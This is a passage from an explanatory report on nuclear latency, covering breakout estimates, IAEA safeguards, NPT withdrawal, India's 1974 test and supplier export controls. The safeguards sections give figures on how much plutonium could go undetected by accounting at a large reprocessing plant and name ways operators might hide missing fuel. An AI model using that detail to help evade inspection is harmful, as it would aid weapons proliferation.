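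Both sides also have a policy to defend. The United States turned against civilian reprocessing in 1977 on non-proliferation grounds, while Pellaud argues for recycling plutonium in power stations. The debate continues, and Pochon (2026), who had a long career in the French nuclear programme, was sympathetic to wider use of reprocessing in a Carnegie Endowment paper.

A state could avoid this question by removing fuel from a power reactor early. This wastes fuel and interrupts the electricity supply but yields plutonium of much better quality. Pellaud himself warns that a "non-negligible fraction" of civilian fuel already in storage is of this kind and deserves more attention from inspectors than it gets.

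### What remains after the material exists

A state with enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium still has to turn it into metal, settle on a design, and make and assemble the parts. It may want to test the weapon, though South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s without announcing a test. It also needs a weapon that an aircraft or missile can carry, which is harder to make than a device that only has to explode at a test site. In news reports, "breakout time" usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, excluding these later steps.

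Published estimates of how long a country would need to build a bomb differ by years. Sagan (2010) compares several in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*. In 1977 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues judged that nine countries with access to fissile material, among them Japan and West Germany, could build and test a bomb within a year if they worked on all the steps at once. They estimated that a country with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, most obviously to build a reprocessing plant, and a country with no nuclear industry at least six. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided the project, from uranium concentrate to six finished weapons, into 196 tasks and estimated that it would take six and a half years at a normal pace and five in a crash programme. Even a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would need about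 four years for its first weapon.

Part of the gap arises because Wohlstetter's one-year countries already had their material, while Harney's had to make it. The rest comes from assumptions about how the work would go. Both teams relied on American experience. Sagan points out that this could make the estimates too short, because it assumes every government is as competent as the American one, or too long, because it includes the careful testing and high reliability that Americans expect. A government could skip much of that work if it accepted a cruder weapon, had bought a design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, or had done the preparatory work in secret before it had any material.

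Past programmes took longer, at least to produce the material. Sagan reproduces figures from a 2005 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study, which covered both failed and successful programmes. Of 18 countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, 7 produced significant quantities, after an average of 14 years. Of 19 interested in reprocessing, 13 did so, after an average of 10 years. Sagan distrusts these averages too, because they combine rich industrial states with poor ones, and early programmes with later ones that faced stricter export controls.

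Politics affects the pace as much as engineering does. Egypt's president in the 1960s, Gamal Abdel Nasser, gave his bomb programme little money or priority, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran it. In Romania the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, hired scientists largely by whether they would support her for a Nobel Prize. Badly run dictatorships can still make progress. North Korea succeeded under sanctions, and inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war found a programme much closer to a weapon than the CIA had believed. Sagan concludes that two states starting from the same technical level would probably take different lengths of time to build a bomb, and that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera".

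### How researchers measure latency

Researchers comparing many countries need a measure of latency, and one approach is to count enrichment and reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, searched public records on the 69 countries that had ever built a research reactor and listed every such plant they could confirm from at least two independent sources. They found 241 plants between 1939 and 2012, in 31 countries, 10 of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. In their main analysis, they count a country without nuclear weapons as latent in any year when it has at least one of these plants in operation. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, use a similar definition and count 32 states.

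This measure concentrates on the hardest step, but it is coarse. A Yugoslav laboratory that separated small amounts of plutonium counts the same as a commercial plant in Japan, unless a researcher uses the dataset's size categories. The dataset may omit secret plants. A simple count of working plants would also overlook a country that had closed its plants but kept the material they produced. South Africa, for example, still had 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in 2002, a decade after dismantling its bombs. The measure also excludes explosives expertise and missiles, which *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* includes in its scale.

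The older approach adds up signs of industrial capacity. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, give 192 countries a score from 0 to 7 for each year up to 2002, with one point for each of these:

- uranium deposits, or uranium already produced
- steel or aluminium production, standing in for metallurgists
- nitric or sulphuric acid production, for chemical engineers
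- nitrogen fertiliser production, for the ability to make explosives
- manufacture of vehicles and of radios or televisions, for specialists in explosives and electronics
- more than three years of running a nuclear reactor, for nuclear engineers
- at least 200 megawatts of electricity capacity, or a rough equivalent

The method is appealing because such statistics exist for almost every country. But a country can score the full 7 points without being able to make any bomb material. Fuhrmann and Tkach note that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all scored 7 in 2001. Sagan found that Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and no reactor, ranked above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and went on to test a bomb in 2006. South Africa scored below 7 despite having built six weapons, because the data showed too little acid and fertiliser production.

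Sagan's explanation is that the index estimates self-sufficiency rather than latency. Self-sufficiency is his term for a country's ability to eventually build a bomb with no outside help, which he notes no state has ever done. Latency is how soon a country could have a bomb from where it is now, and the fuel cycle affects that far more than steel does.

The choice of measure affects public debate as well as scholarship. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons "if they have the required fissile material". Greenpeace turned this into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build them within months. By the plant count, far fewer countries even had the means to make fissile material.

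That number could now rise for commercial reasons. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, countries are considering building their own enrichment plants to protect against supply interruptions. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, argues that who is close to a bomb matters as much as how close they are, and observes that Germany's share in Urenco worries almost nobody.

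## What inspectors can detect and how a state can leave the treaty

The treaty allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to own plants that can make bomb material, so other governments depend on inspectors to warn them if it misuses one. Inspectors applying IAEA safeguards cannot stop a government from taking plutonium out of a store, but they aim to discover the loss before anyone could turn the plutonium into a weapon, while other states still have time to respond.

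### Deadlines for detection

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA, along with the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building, audit the accounts, and count, weigh and sample the material. They also seal containers and install cameras to monitor the material between visits. At a power reactor, inspectors mostly count, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies. To hide a missing assembly, the operator might install a dummy or borrow a real one from another site during the inspection. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists both tricks.

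How often inspectors should return depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, a period the IAEA calls the conversion time. The table combines conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary with detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
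| The same materials as oxides or in unused fuel | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised on dummy parts, and made and tested every non-nuclear component. This assumption is pessimistic for most countries but reasonable for a government that planned the diversion. The times leave out transport and final assembly.

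Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time for separated plutonium. A government that removed plutonium just after an inspection could make finished metal weapon parts before the next one, unless a camera or a broken seal revealed the removal. The 2001 glossary says only that detection time should correspond "approximately" to conversion time, and for the most dangerous materials the difference favours the state.

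### Measurement error at a reprocessing plant

Counting does not work at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium is in solutions, powders and residues inside pipes. The operator has to measure it and calculate the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Because every measurement has some error, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the expected error for plutonium reprocessing as a standard deviation of 1 percent.

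A plant with the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant would reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. If the fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, that is 8,000 kg of plutonium, and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 percent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if the operator diverted nothing, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about a third of years.

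To limit false accusations, the IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, which here means ignoring any apparent loss below about 132 kg. An operator who took 8 kg over the year would have about a 6 percent chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 5 percent for an honest operator. To face a 90 percent chance of detection, the agency's "high" standard, the operator would have to take about 234 kg, enough for 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

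More frequent accounting makes losses easier to detect. About 667 kg would pass through the plant in a month, so an error of 1 percent would be less than 7 kg. A loss of 8 kg in that month would set off the alarm about a third of the time, although keeping the error to 1 percent would be difficult while the plant was running. An operator who took less than a kilogram a month would still be very hard to catch this way.

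These figures describe accounting alone. To remove the plutonium, the operator would also have to defeat the cameras and seals, and perhaps install pipework that inspectors would find when they compared the plant with its declared design. But at this scale inspectors cannot confirm through accounting that a bomb's worth of plutonium is still there, so they depend heavily on the other measures.

Accounting works better at enrichment plants, where the expected error is 0.2 percent. A plant making 100 tonnes of 4.5 percent fuel a year, enough for about five large reactors, would take in roughly 7,270 kg of uranium-235. The error would be about 15 kg, well below the significant quantity of 75 kg. Inspectors there worry more that the operator will secretly make highly enriched uranium, so they wipe surfaces with cloths and test the dust for it.

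### The Additional Protocol

Measurements at declared sites reveal nothing about a secret plant. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections throughout the 1980s while it developed enrichment at undeclared sites. After that programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA began work on stronger inspections, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept.

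A state that accepts the Additional Protocol has to tell the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. This lets them look for undeclared material.

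With this access, the IAEA can reach the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Without an Additional Protocol, it usually concludes only that the declared material remains in peaceful use. In June 2026 Japan told the IAEA's Board of Governors that 140 states had both an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind under the NPT. The European Union told the board that the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

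Several states with sensitive plants are missing from the 140. Brazil has three safeguarded enrichment facilities and Argentina has two, according to a 2025 United Nations document. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists Brazil as having no protocol and urges Argentina to conclude one. North Korea has never had one, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

Brazil told the 2026 Review Conference that Additional Protocols are voluntary and that nobody can make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. This reading of the treaty is sound, since Article III requires safeguards but does not mention a protocol that the IAEA wrote almost thirty years later. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency, which carries out more than 100 inspections a year. These inspections provide real reassurance about known sites but are a weaker substitute for the right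 to investigate unknown ones.

Saudi Arabia may become another exception. A planned nuclear agreement with the United States would leave it free to enrich uranium without an Additional Protocol, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Inspectors could visit any part of a declared site with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, but they would have no such right elsewhere. IAEA head Rafael Grossi called this "a very satisfactory outcome". The Saudi crown prince has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, which makes undeclared sites a particular concern.

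### A simulation of hiding and finding

New technology could make secret plants easier to hide or easier to find. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a computer simulation of both effects. In it, AI models that can replace scarce experts and 3D printing of centrifuge parts favour hiding, while better satellites, sensors and software for analysing trade data favour detection.

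The simulation gives detection a starting score of 50 and hiding a starting score of 20. The hiding score grows quickly at first and levels off towards 120, because commercial demand drives the technology but physics eventually limits it. The detection score rises in occasional steps, since governments have tended to improve inspection only after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme is close to 100 percent when detection is far ahead, and it falls to 10 percent when hiding is far ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that a state somewhere in the world attempts a secret weapons programme about once every twenty years. In one version of the simulation, attempts become more frequent as hiding gets easier, reaching up to four times that rate.

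The table gives the resulting probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, rising attempts | Large upgrades, rising attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

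Large investments in detection almost eliminate the risk in the slow case but barely change it in the fast case, where hiding overtakes detection within about a year and a half with or without them. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case governments would do better to restrict the enabling technologies or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

Allison and Herzog present the simulation as a way to organise the problem and say it is not a forecast. The probabilities follow almost directly from the assumptions. In the fast case with ordinary upgrades, hiding is ahead for nearly nine years, and 0.05 attempts a year with a 90 percent chance of escaping notice give about 0.4 expected undetected attempts, which corresponds to the 33 percent probability in the table. One of the sensitivity results looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent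 would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their equation gives a reduction of about 6 percent. The comparison between slow and fast growth is more useful than any single number.

### Why inspections leave latency alone

A hedging government that declares everything can pass every inspection. Allison and Herzog, drawing on the political scientist Vipin Narang, suggest that strong detection may even encourage hedging, because a state that expects inspectors to catch a secret programme has more reason to develop its nuclear abilities legally.

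IAEA analysts map the routes by which each state could obtain a bomb's worth of material, and they use the results to decide where to inspect. According to the agency's 2022 glossary, this work involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of those routes. If a country builds a reprocessing plant, the agency responds with more inspections, but it has no power to forbid the plant or limit the plutonium stored there.

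Those extra inspections cannot restore the time that the new plant has removed. Other governments might have one to three months between a diversion and finished bomb parts when all of a state's plutonium is in used fuel, but only one to three weeks once it is a separated oxide. Governments also lose most of their information if inspections stop. The IAEA (2026) reports that it halted inspections in Iran when Israel and the United States attacked nuclear facilities there in June 2025.

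### Withdrawal under Article X

A state can also end inspections lawfully by withdrawing from the treaty under Article X. It must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" led it to leave. Those events must relate to the treaty's subject, but the state itself judges whether they are serious enough, and nobody has to approve its reasons.

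The notice period gives the Security Council time to negotiate or impose penalties. But a comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A state with a large stock of separated plutonium could accept inspections until the notice period ended, then make its first bomb parts within weeks, without having diverted anything while it was a member.

The treaty has no rule for the reactors, plants and material that a departing state acquired as a member. European governments have argued since the mid-2000s that the state should return what foreign suppliers provided or keep it under safeguards, because the suppliers sold it in exchange for a promise of peaceful use. Many non-aligned states reply that Article X contains no such condition and that adding one would require an amendment. Both sides can cite the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties,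 under which withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but does not undo legal situations that the treaty created earlier. Such a situation could be either the state's ownership of a plant or the peaceful-use promise attached to it.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant, and the radioactive decay products in them indicated that operators had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that it suspected held waste from the reprocessing. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, citing a US-South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's alleged bias.

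After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. It announced its withdrawal again on 10 January 2003 (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026).

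This time North Korea claimed that it needed to wait only one more day, because it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993. Some lawyers argued that a suspended notice cannot be saved for later and that a new three-month period had to begin. That period would have ended in April 2003, so the dispute over dates mattered only until then. A more lasting objection is that a state already violating its safeguards should not be able to escape the consequences by leaving the treaty.

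The Security Council discussed the matter in April 2003 but took no action, and it did not impose broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The IAEA had detected the false declaration about fourteen years before that test, so the main failure was in how governments responded. Inspectors returned to North Korea for a time but have had no access since 2009. The Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that Grossi had described another extension to the country's enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

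### Proposals to make withdrawal costly

Most proposals since 2003 try to settle the consequences of withdrawal before another state gives notice. In Resolution 1887, adopted in 2009, the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. The Council also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back material and equipment if a buyer ends its safeguards agreement. This doesn't require amending the treaty, because the buyer accepts the condition in the sales agreement.

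Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council go further and adopt a standing resolution for any state that withdraws after the IAEA has found it in violation. The state would have to keep its existing nuclear material and facilities under safeguards permanently, and the council would treat its withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which is the legal basis for sanctions. The advantage is that members would agree on the rule before they knew which of their allies it might affect. The council has not adopted the resolution, and even if it did, any permanent member could still veto sanctions in a particular case.

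Return clauses would have achieved little against North Korea, which had itself built the reactor and reprocessing plant for its plutonium programme. They would also be hard to enforce elsewhere, since a used reactor is too radioactive to ship back and suppliers cannot take back the training they provided. A rule that kept every facility under safeguards would also cover domestically built plants, but inspectors would still need the withdrawing government to let them in.

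## Peaceful nuclear explosions and India's 1974 test

India never joined the NPT, unlike North Korea, which hid its plutonium work and then left the treaty. India therefore broke no NPT commitment when it exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The label sounded less strange then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both been using nuclear explosions for civilian engineering for years.

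### The American and Soviet programmes

The US Atomic Energy Commission announced its Plowshare programme in June 1958, taking the name from the biblical verse about beating swords into plowshares. A nuclear device small enough to lower down a shaft could replace thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosive. Planners hoped to dig canals and harbours, cut railways through mountains, and break up deep rock to release natural gas, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023).

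The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* counts 27 tests, with 35 detonations, between 1961 and 1973. In the best-known test, Sedan, engineers set off a 104-kiloton device under the Nevada desert in July 1962. It left a crater almost 400 metres wide and about 100 metres deep, and the wind carried its fallout as far as the Midwest. A year later, the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. Physics Today describes this rule as a continuing risk to Plowshare. An explosion that digs a hole has to break the surface, so some debris always escapes. The Atomic Energy Commission planned to blast a harbour in Alaska with one 200-kiloton device and four of 20 kilotons, but cancelled the project after years of environmental studies.

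Gas production looked more promising. In three tests in New Mexico and Colorado, engineers used nuclear explosions to fracture rock that held gas too tightly for ordinary wells. The method worked, but people in Colorado worried that the gas would contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. By 1974 the tests had cost about $82 million, and planners expected 25 years of gas production to recover only 15 to 40 percent of that amount. Meanwhile, drillers were learning to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid. Plowshare ended in 1975 without any commercial projects.

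The Department of Energy lists 15 of the 27 tests as experiments to develop the explosives themselves, many of them aimed at "clean" devices that would leave less radioactivity. None of the 15 excavated anything or produced gas. The Commission had recognised from the start that civilian explosives would closely resemble weapons in design, so it ran the programme under secrecy rules.

The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for 13 applications. Over half were used either to hollow out caverns in salt for storing gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas, or to produce shock waves that geologists recorded to map the Earth's crust. Soviet crews also used nuclear explosions to squeeze shut burning gas wells, including one in Uzbekistan in 1966 that had been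 on fire for almost three years. The largest civilian explosion, at 140 kilotons, made a reservoir in Kazakhstan whose banks were still radioactive decades later. Unlike the American explosions, the Soviet ones reached practical use, but Nordyke found that little had been published on the technical results, so it is hard to say whether they were worth their cost.

### Article V and the ban on all explosive devices

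When governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, most of these disappointments had not yet happened. Non-nuclear states had reason to think they might be giving up a valuable tool, and Article V was meant to compensate them. Nuclear-weapon states were to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available without discrimination and under international observation, either through an international body or by direct agreement with the customer. The supplier would have brought, guarded, buried and fired the device, so the customer could have gained a harbour, for example, without learning how to build the explosive.

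India and Brazil objected to this division during the negotiations because it would leave them permanently dependent on the nuclear powers. The United States answered that nobody could separate the two technologies. A device that can move a hillside can also destroy a city, and a civilian explosion gives its designers much of the information they would get from a weapons test, above all whether the design works. If Articles I and II had covered only weapons, a non-nuclear-weapon state could have lawfully built and tested a bomb by calling it an excavation tool.

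The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, used different wording. It defines a nuclear weapon as a nuclear explosive with characteristics suited to use in war, and it has a separate article on peaceful explosions. Argentina and Brazil took this as permission to develop peaceful nuclear explosives. The United States replied that every existing nuclear explosive met the treaty's definition of a weapon, so the treaty would permit none until someone developed a device that fell outside that definition.

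No nuclear-weapon state ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V. American officials considered offering the service to India in a 1972 study, available from the National Security Archive. They worried that this would make the offer less valuable to states that had signed the NPT, and doubted that India would accept if it had to give up building its own device. Sisco (1972) called the idea unpromising in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, a State Department briefing.

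### What India promised its suppliers

India's plutonium almost certainly came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply it as development aid, paying for the design and manufacture while India provided the site and labour, according to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. India therefore needed no enrichment plant and could make some of the fuel itself. The reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India was separating plutonium in a reprocessing plant it had built next to the reactor.

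In its contract with Canada, India promised to use the reactor and "any products resulting from its use" only for peaceful purposes (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). The American contract restricted the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", but neither contract excluded explosions.

Inspection was weak as well. In April 1960 a Canadian diplomat showed an American official a confidential letter about fuel for the reactor, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its terms. India's atomic energy commission would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although, according to the letter, nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel. The American said he thought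 Canada had no safeguards at all.

The Canadian privately agreed that the terms were bad, but explained that Canada had little to build on because the 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards. Canadian officials also feared that if they insisted, India would finish the reactor alone with its own fuel, and that a breakdown would embarrass Canada. This was a common problem for suppliers in the Atoms for Peace years, because a buyer with a nearly complete reactor could manage without the supplier more easily than the supplier could withdraw.

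### The warnings of 1970 and 1971

Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 were alarmed by data suggesting that India was working towards a nuclear device, Firstpost reports. India later stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. According to Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in a letter of October 1971 that using Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device would make Canada reassess its nuclear cooperation. She replied that she saw no need to interpret the agreements in advance for a hypothetical case.

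The United States gave its warning in a diplomatic note delivered in Bombay on 16 November 1970. It described the technology of peaceful explosives as "indistinguishable" from that of weapons and their development as "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". It added that it would not regard using CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive as a peaceful use under the heavy-water contract.

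Indian representatives had already told the Americans that they disagreed, and that using nuclear explosives to build canals or reservoirs would not break the promise. By the end of 1971 both suppliers had stated their interpretation and India had declined to accept it. The wording of the contracts was unchanged, and a supplier could not amend them by sending a note about its interpretation.

The papers attached to Sisco's briefing show that the United States had few remedies. It could stop supplying enriched fuel to Tarapur, a pair of American-built power reactors, but India might then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million on the construction loan. If India built a device with plutonium from a reactor the United States had not assisted, the Americans would have no legal ground for stopping deliveries. India was not a party to the NPT, so it could only be in breach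 of its bilateral contracts.

### The test and India's defence

Indian scientists fired the device in a shaft about 100 metres below the Thar Desert, at Pokhran in Rajasthan. They announced a yield of about 12 kilotons. Foreign seismologists mostly estimated around 4 to 6 kilotons, and some Indian participants later gave figures in between. The yield is relevant to how well the design worked, but not to whether India kept its promises.

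India's government described the explosion as an experiment in civilian uses of nuclear explosives, such as mining and earth-moving. A few days later, Dawn reported at the time, Gandhi wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to assure him of India's peaceful intentions. Her legal position was stronger than her critics acknowledged. India had not joined any treaty banning such a device, the United States and the Soviet Union had both run programmes of peaceful nuclear explosions, and the supply contracts did not mention such explosions.

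On the day of the test, American diplomats in New Delhi checked the record for deception. In the embassy cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) noted that Gandhi had spoken publicly a year earlier about studying the geological and ecological aspects of nuclear explosions. He concluded, "We find no dissimulation here."

Raja Ramanna, who directed the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, contradicting India's claim that it was a peaceful nuclear explosive. According to Dawn, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment has written that India now admits it tested a weapon design. But India did not build an arsenal soon after the test. Burr dates its basic decision to produce nuclear weapons to the 1980s, and *The Imagined Arsenal*, a Wilson Center working paper, describes a long scholarly dispute over whether the test was a step in a strategic plan or a response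 to domestic and foreign politics. An American government paper written within two weeks of the explosion called it an attempt at major-power status "on the cheap".

These accounts are compatible. A government can want both prestige and a future weapons option, and some of its scientists may have believed that nuclear explosives would be useful for mining. In the years after the test, India had plutonium and a tested design but no deployed weapons, which is about the most advanced form of latency possible.

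### How Canada and the United States responded

Canada suspended all nuclear cooperation within days and asked other governments to do the same. Trudeau called the test a "betrayal", and his government recalled Canadians working on another Indian reactor, Firstpost reports. Canada formally ended the cooperation in 1976 and did not sign a new nuclear agreement with India until 2010.

The United States reacted much more quietly. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* set out options that ranged from doing almost nothing to withholding economic aid. One option was to help India with its peaceful explosions in the hope of steering the programme away from weapons. The working group also recognised that other countries would see a weak reaction as a sign that Washington no longer took proliferation seriously.

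The United States was slow to confront India about the heavy water. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* argued that there was a "compelling political need" to raise the matter, since India had apparently done what the 1970 note had warned against. But it advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur. Those assurances protected future plutonium, which may have mattered more than arguing over plutonium that India had already exploded. But the delay made the United States seem to be ignoring its own warning.

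Anger in Congress over the American role in CIRUS contributed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The test also led supplier states to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exempted India from its main export restriction in 2008.

### Rules about purpose and rules about objects

Canada and the United States both changed the wording of their contracts. From December 1974 Canada required buyers to promise not to use its nuclear exports for any explosive device, and the 1978 act required the same of countries signing new cooperation agreements with the United States. Under the old contracts, the same device could be lawful or unlawful depending on its owner's purpose. The new contracts, like Article II of the NPT, prohibited nuclear explosives even for peaceful purposes such as digging a canal.

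A purpose rule is weak because outsiders can't apply it without knowing what a government intends, and in India's case they didn't know. In August 1972 American intelligence agencies put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". They later concluded that their evidence had justified odds of 60 to 40. Even the 1974 test, which showed that India had a device, did not establish what the device was for, because the same test could serve mining, prestige and a later weapons programme.

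An object rule also forbids some harmless activity. If nuclear excavation had been as useful as its promoters hoped, the NPT would have denied it to countries with no interest in weapons, unless a nuclear power did the work for them. Because the technology failed commercially, those countries lost little. For nuclear fuel, however, Article IV sets a purpose rule that permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. An object rule against enrichment and reprocessing plants would take away something that power companies use.

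A state can also come very close to making a nuclear explosive device without breaching the NPT. If India had joined the treaty in 1970 and accepted inspections, it would have breached Article II by building the device, but it could have kept the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the separated plutonium, all under safeguards.

### The end of the civilian category

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty in their own arms control. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either side could have avoided the limit by calling a larger test civilian, so they signed a companion treaty on peaceful explosions in May 1976. It set the same limit for each civilian explosion and a limit of 1.5 megatons for a group fired together, with foreign observers on site for the largest groups.

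The negotiators also agreed that testing a new civilian explosive did not count as a peaceful application. Each side had to carry out such tests at its weapons test sites and under the weapons treaty. By that standard, more than half of Plowshare's tests would not have qualified as peaceful. The two governments still classified explosions by purpose, but to make this workable they had to treat developing the device as military.

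That same month, Jimmy Carter, then running for president, proposed a simpler approach: a five-year halt to all nuclear explosions, including "so-called 'peaceful'" ones (quoted in Leonard 2017). His administration pursued a comprehensive ban but did not obtain one, and the Soviet Union continued its civilian explosions until 1988.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. China wanted an exception for civilian explosions but settled for a clause that allows a future review conference to consider one. All the parties at the conference would have to agree and then amend the treaty in a way that excluded any military benefit. The treaty has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including India, have not ratified it.

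At their 2000 review conference, the NPT's parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of the test-ban treaty. The article remains in the text, but no government now offers or requests peaceful nuclear explosions.

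## How supplier states restrict enrichment and reprocessing technology

After India's test, Canada and the United States could tighten their own contracts, but a buyer who disliked the new terms could go to France or West Germany instead. Supplier governments therefore met in informal groups outside the NPT to try to agree on common conditions.

### The Zangger Committee's trigger list

Article III forbids exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. The same rule applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The treaty does not define that equipment, so a company in a country with a broad definition could lose orders to a competitor in a country with a narrow one. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that exported nuclear goods, or expected to, met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger,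 to agree on what the phrase covered. The Zangger Committee's *History* describes "fair commercial competition" as part of their aim.

The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, drew up the "trigger list" of items whose export triggers IAEA safeguards. The buyer must promise not to divert the material to nuclear explosives, accept inspections, and re-export only to states that also accept them. The committee works by consensus and its decisions are not legally binding, so each member applies the list through its own export laws.

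The list had a serious gap. Article III covers only equipment and material, so the committee left out technology, meaning blueprints, manufacturing know-how and training. The list also did not discourage selling a reprocessing plant to a government willing to admit inspectors. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, stayed outside the committee and could undercut its members.

### The suppliers' meetings and the call for restraint

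Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, agreed in August 1974 to bring the main nuclear suppliers together. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he did it. He chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference, the other option his advisers offered. France mattered most, because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. French officials worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel" of those that had one. France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would make all its decisions by consensus.

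Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975. *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines*, a State Department memorandum (Springsteen, 1975), reports that they finished their guidelines that November. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

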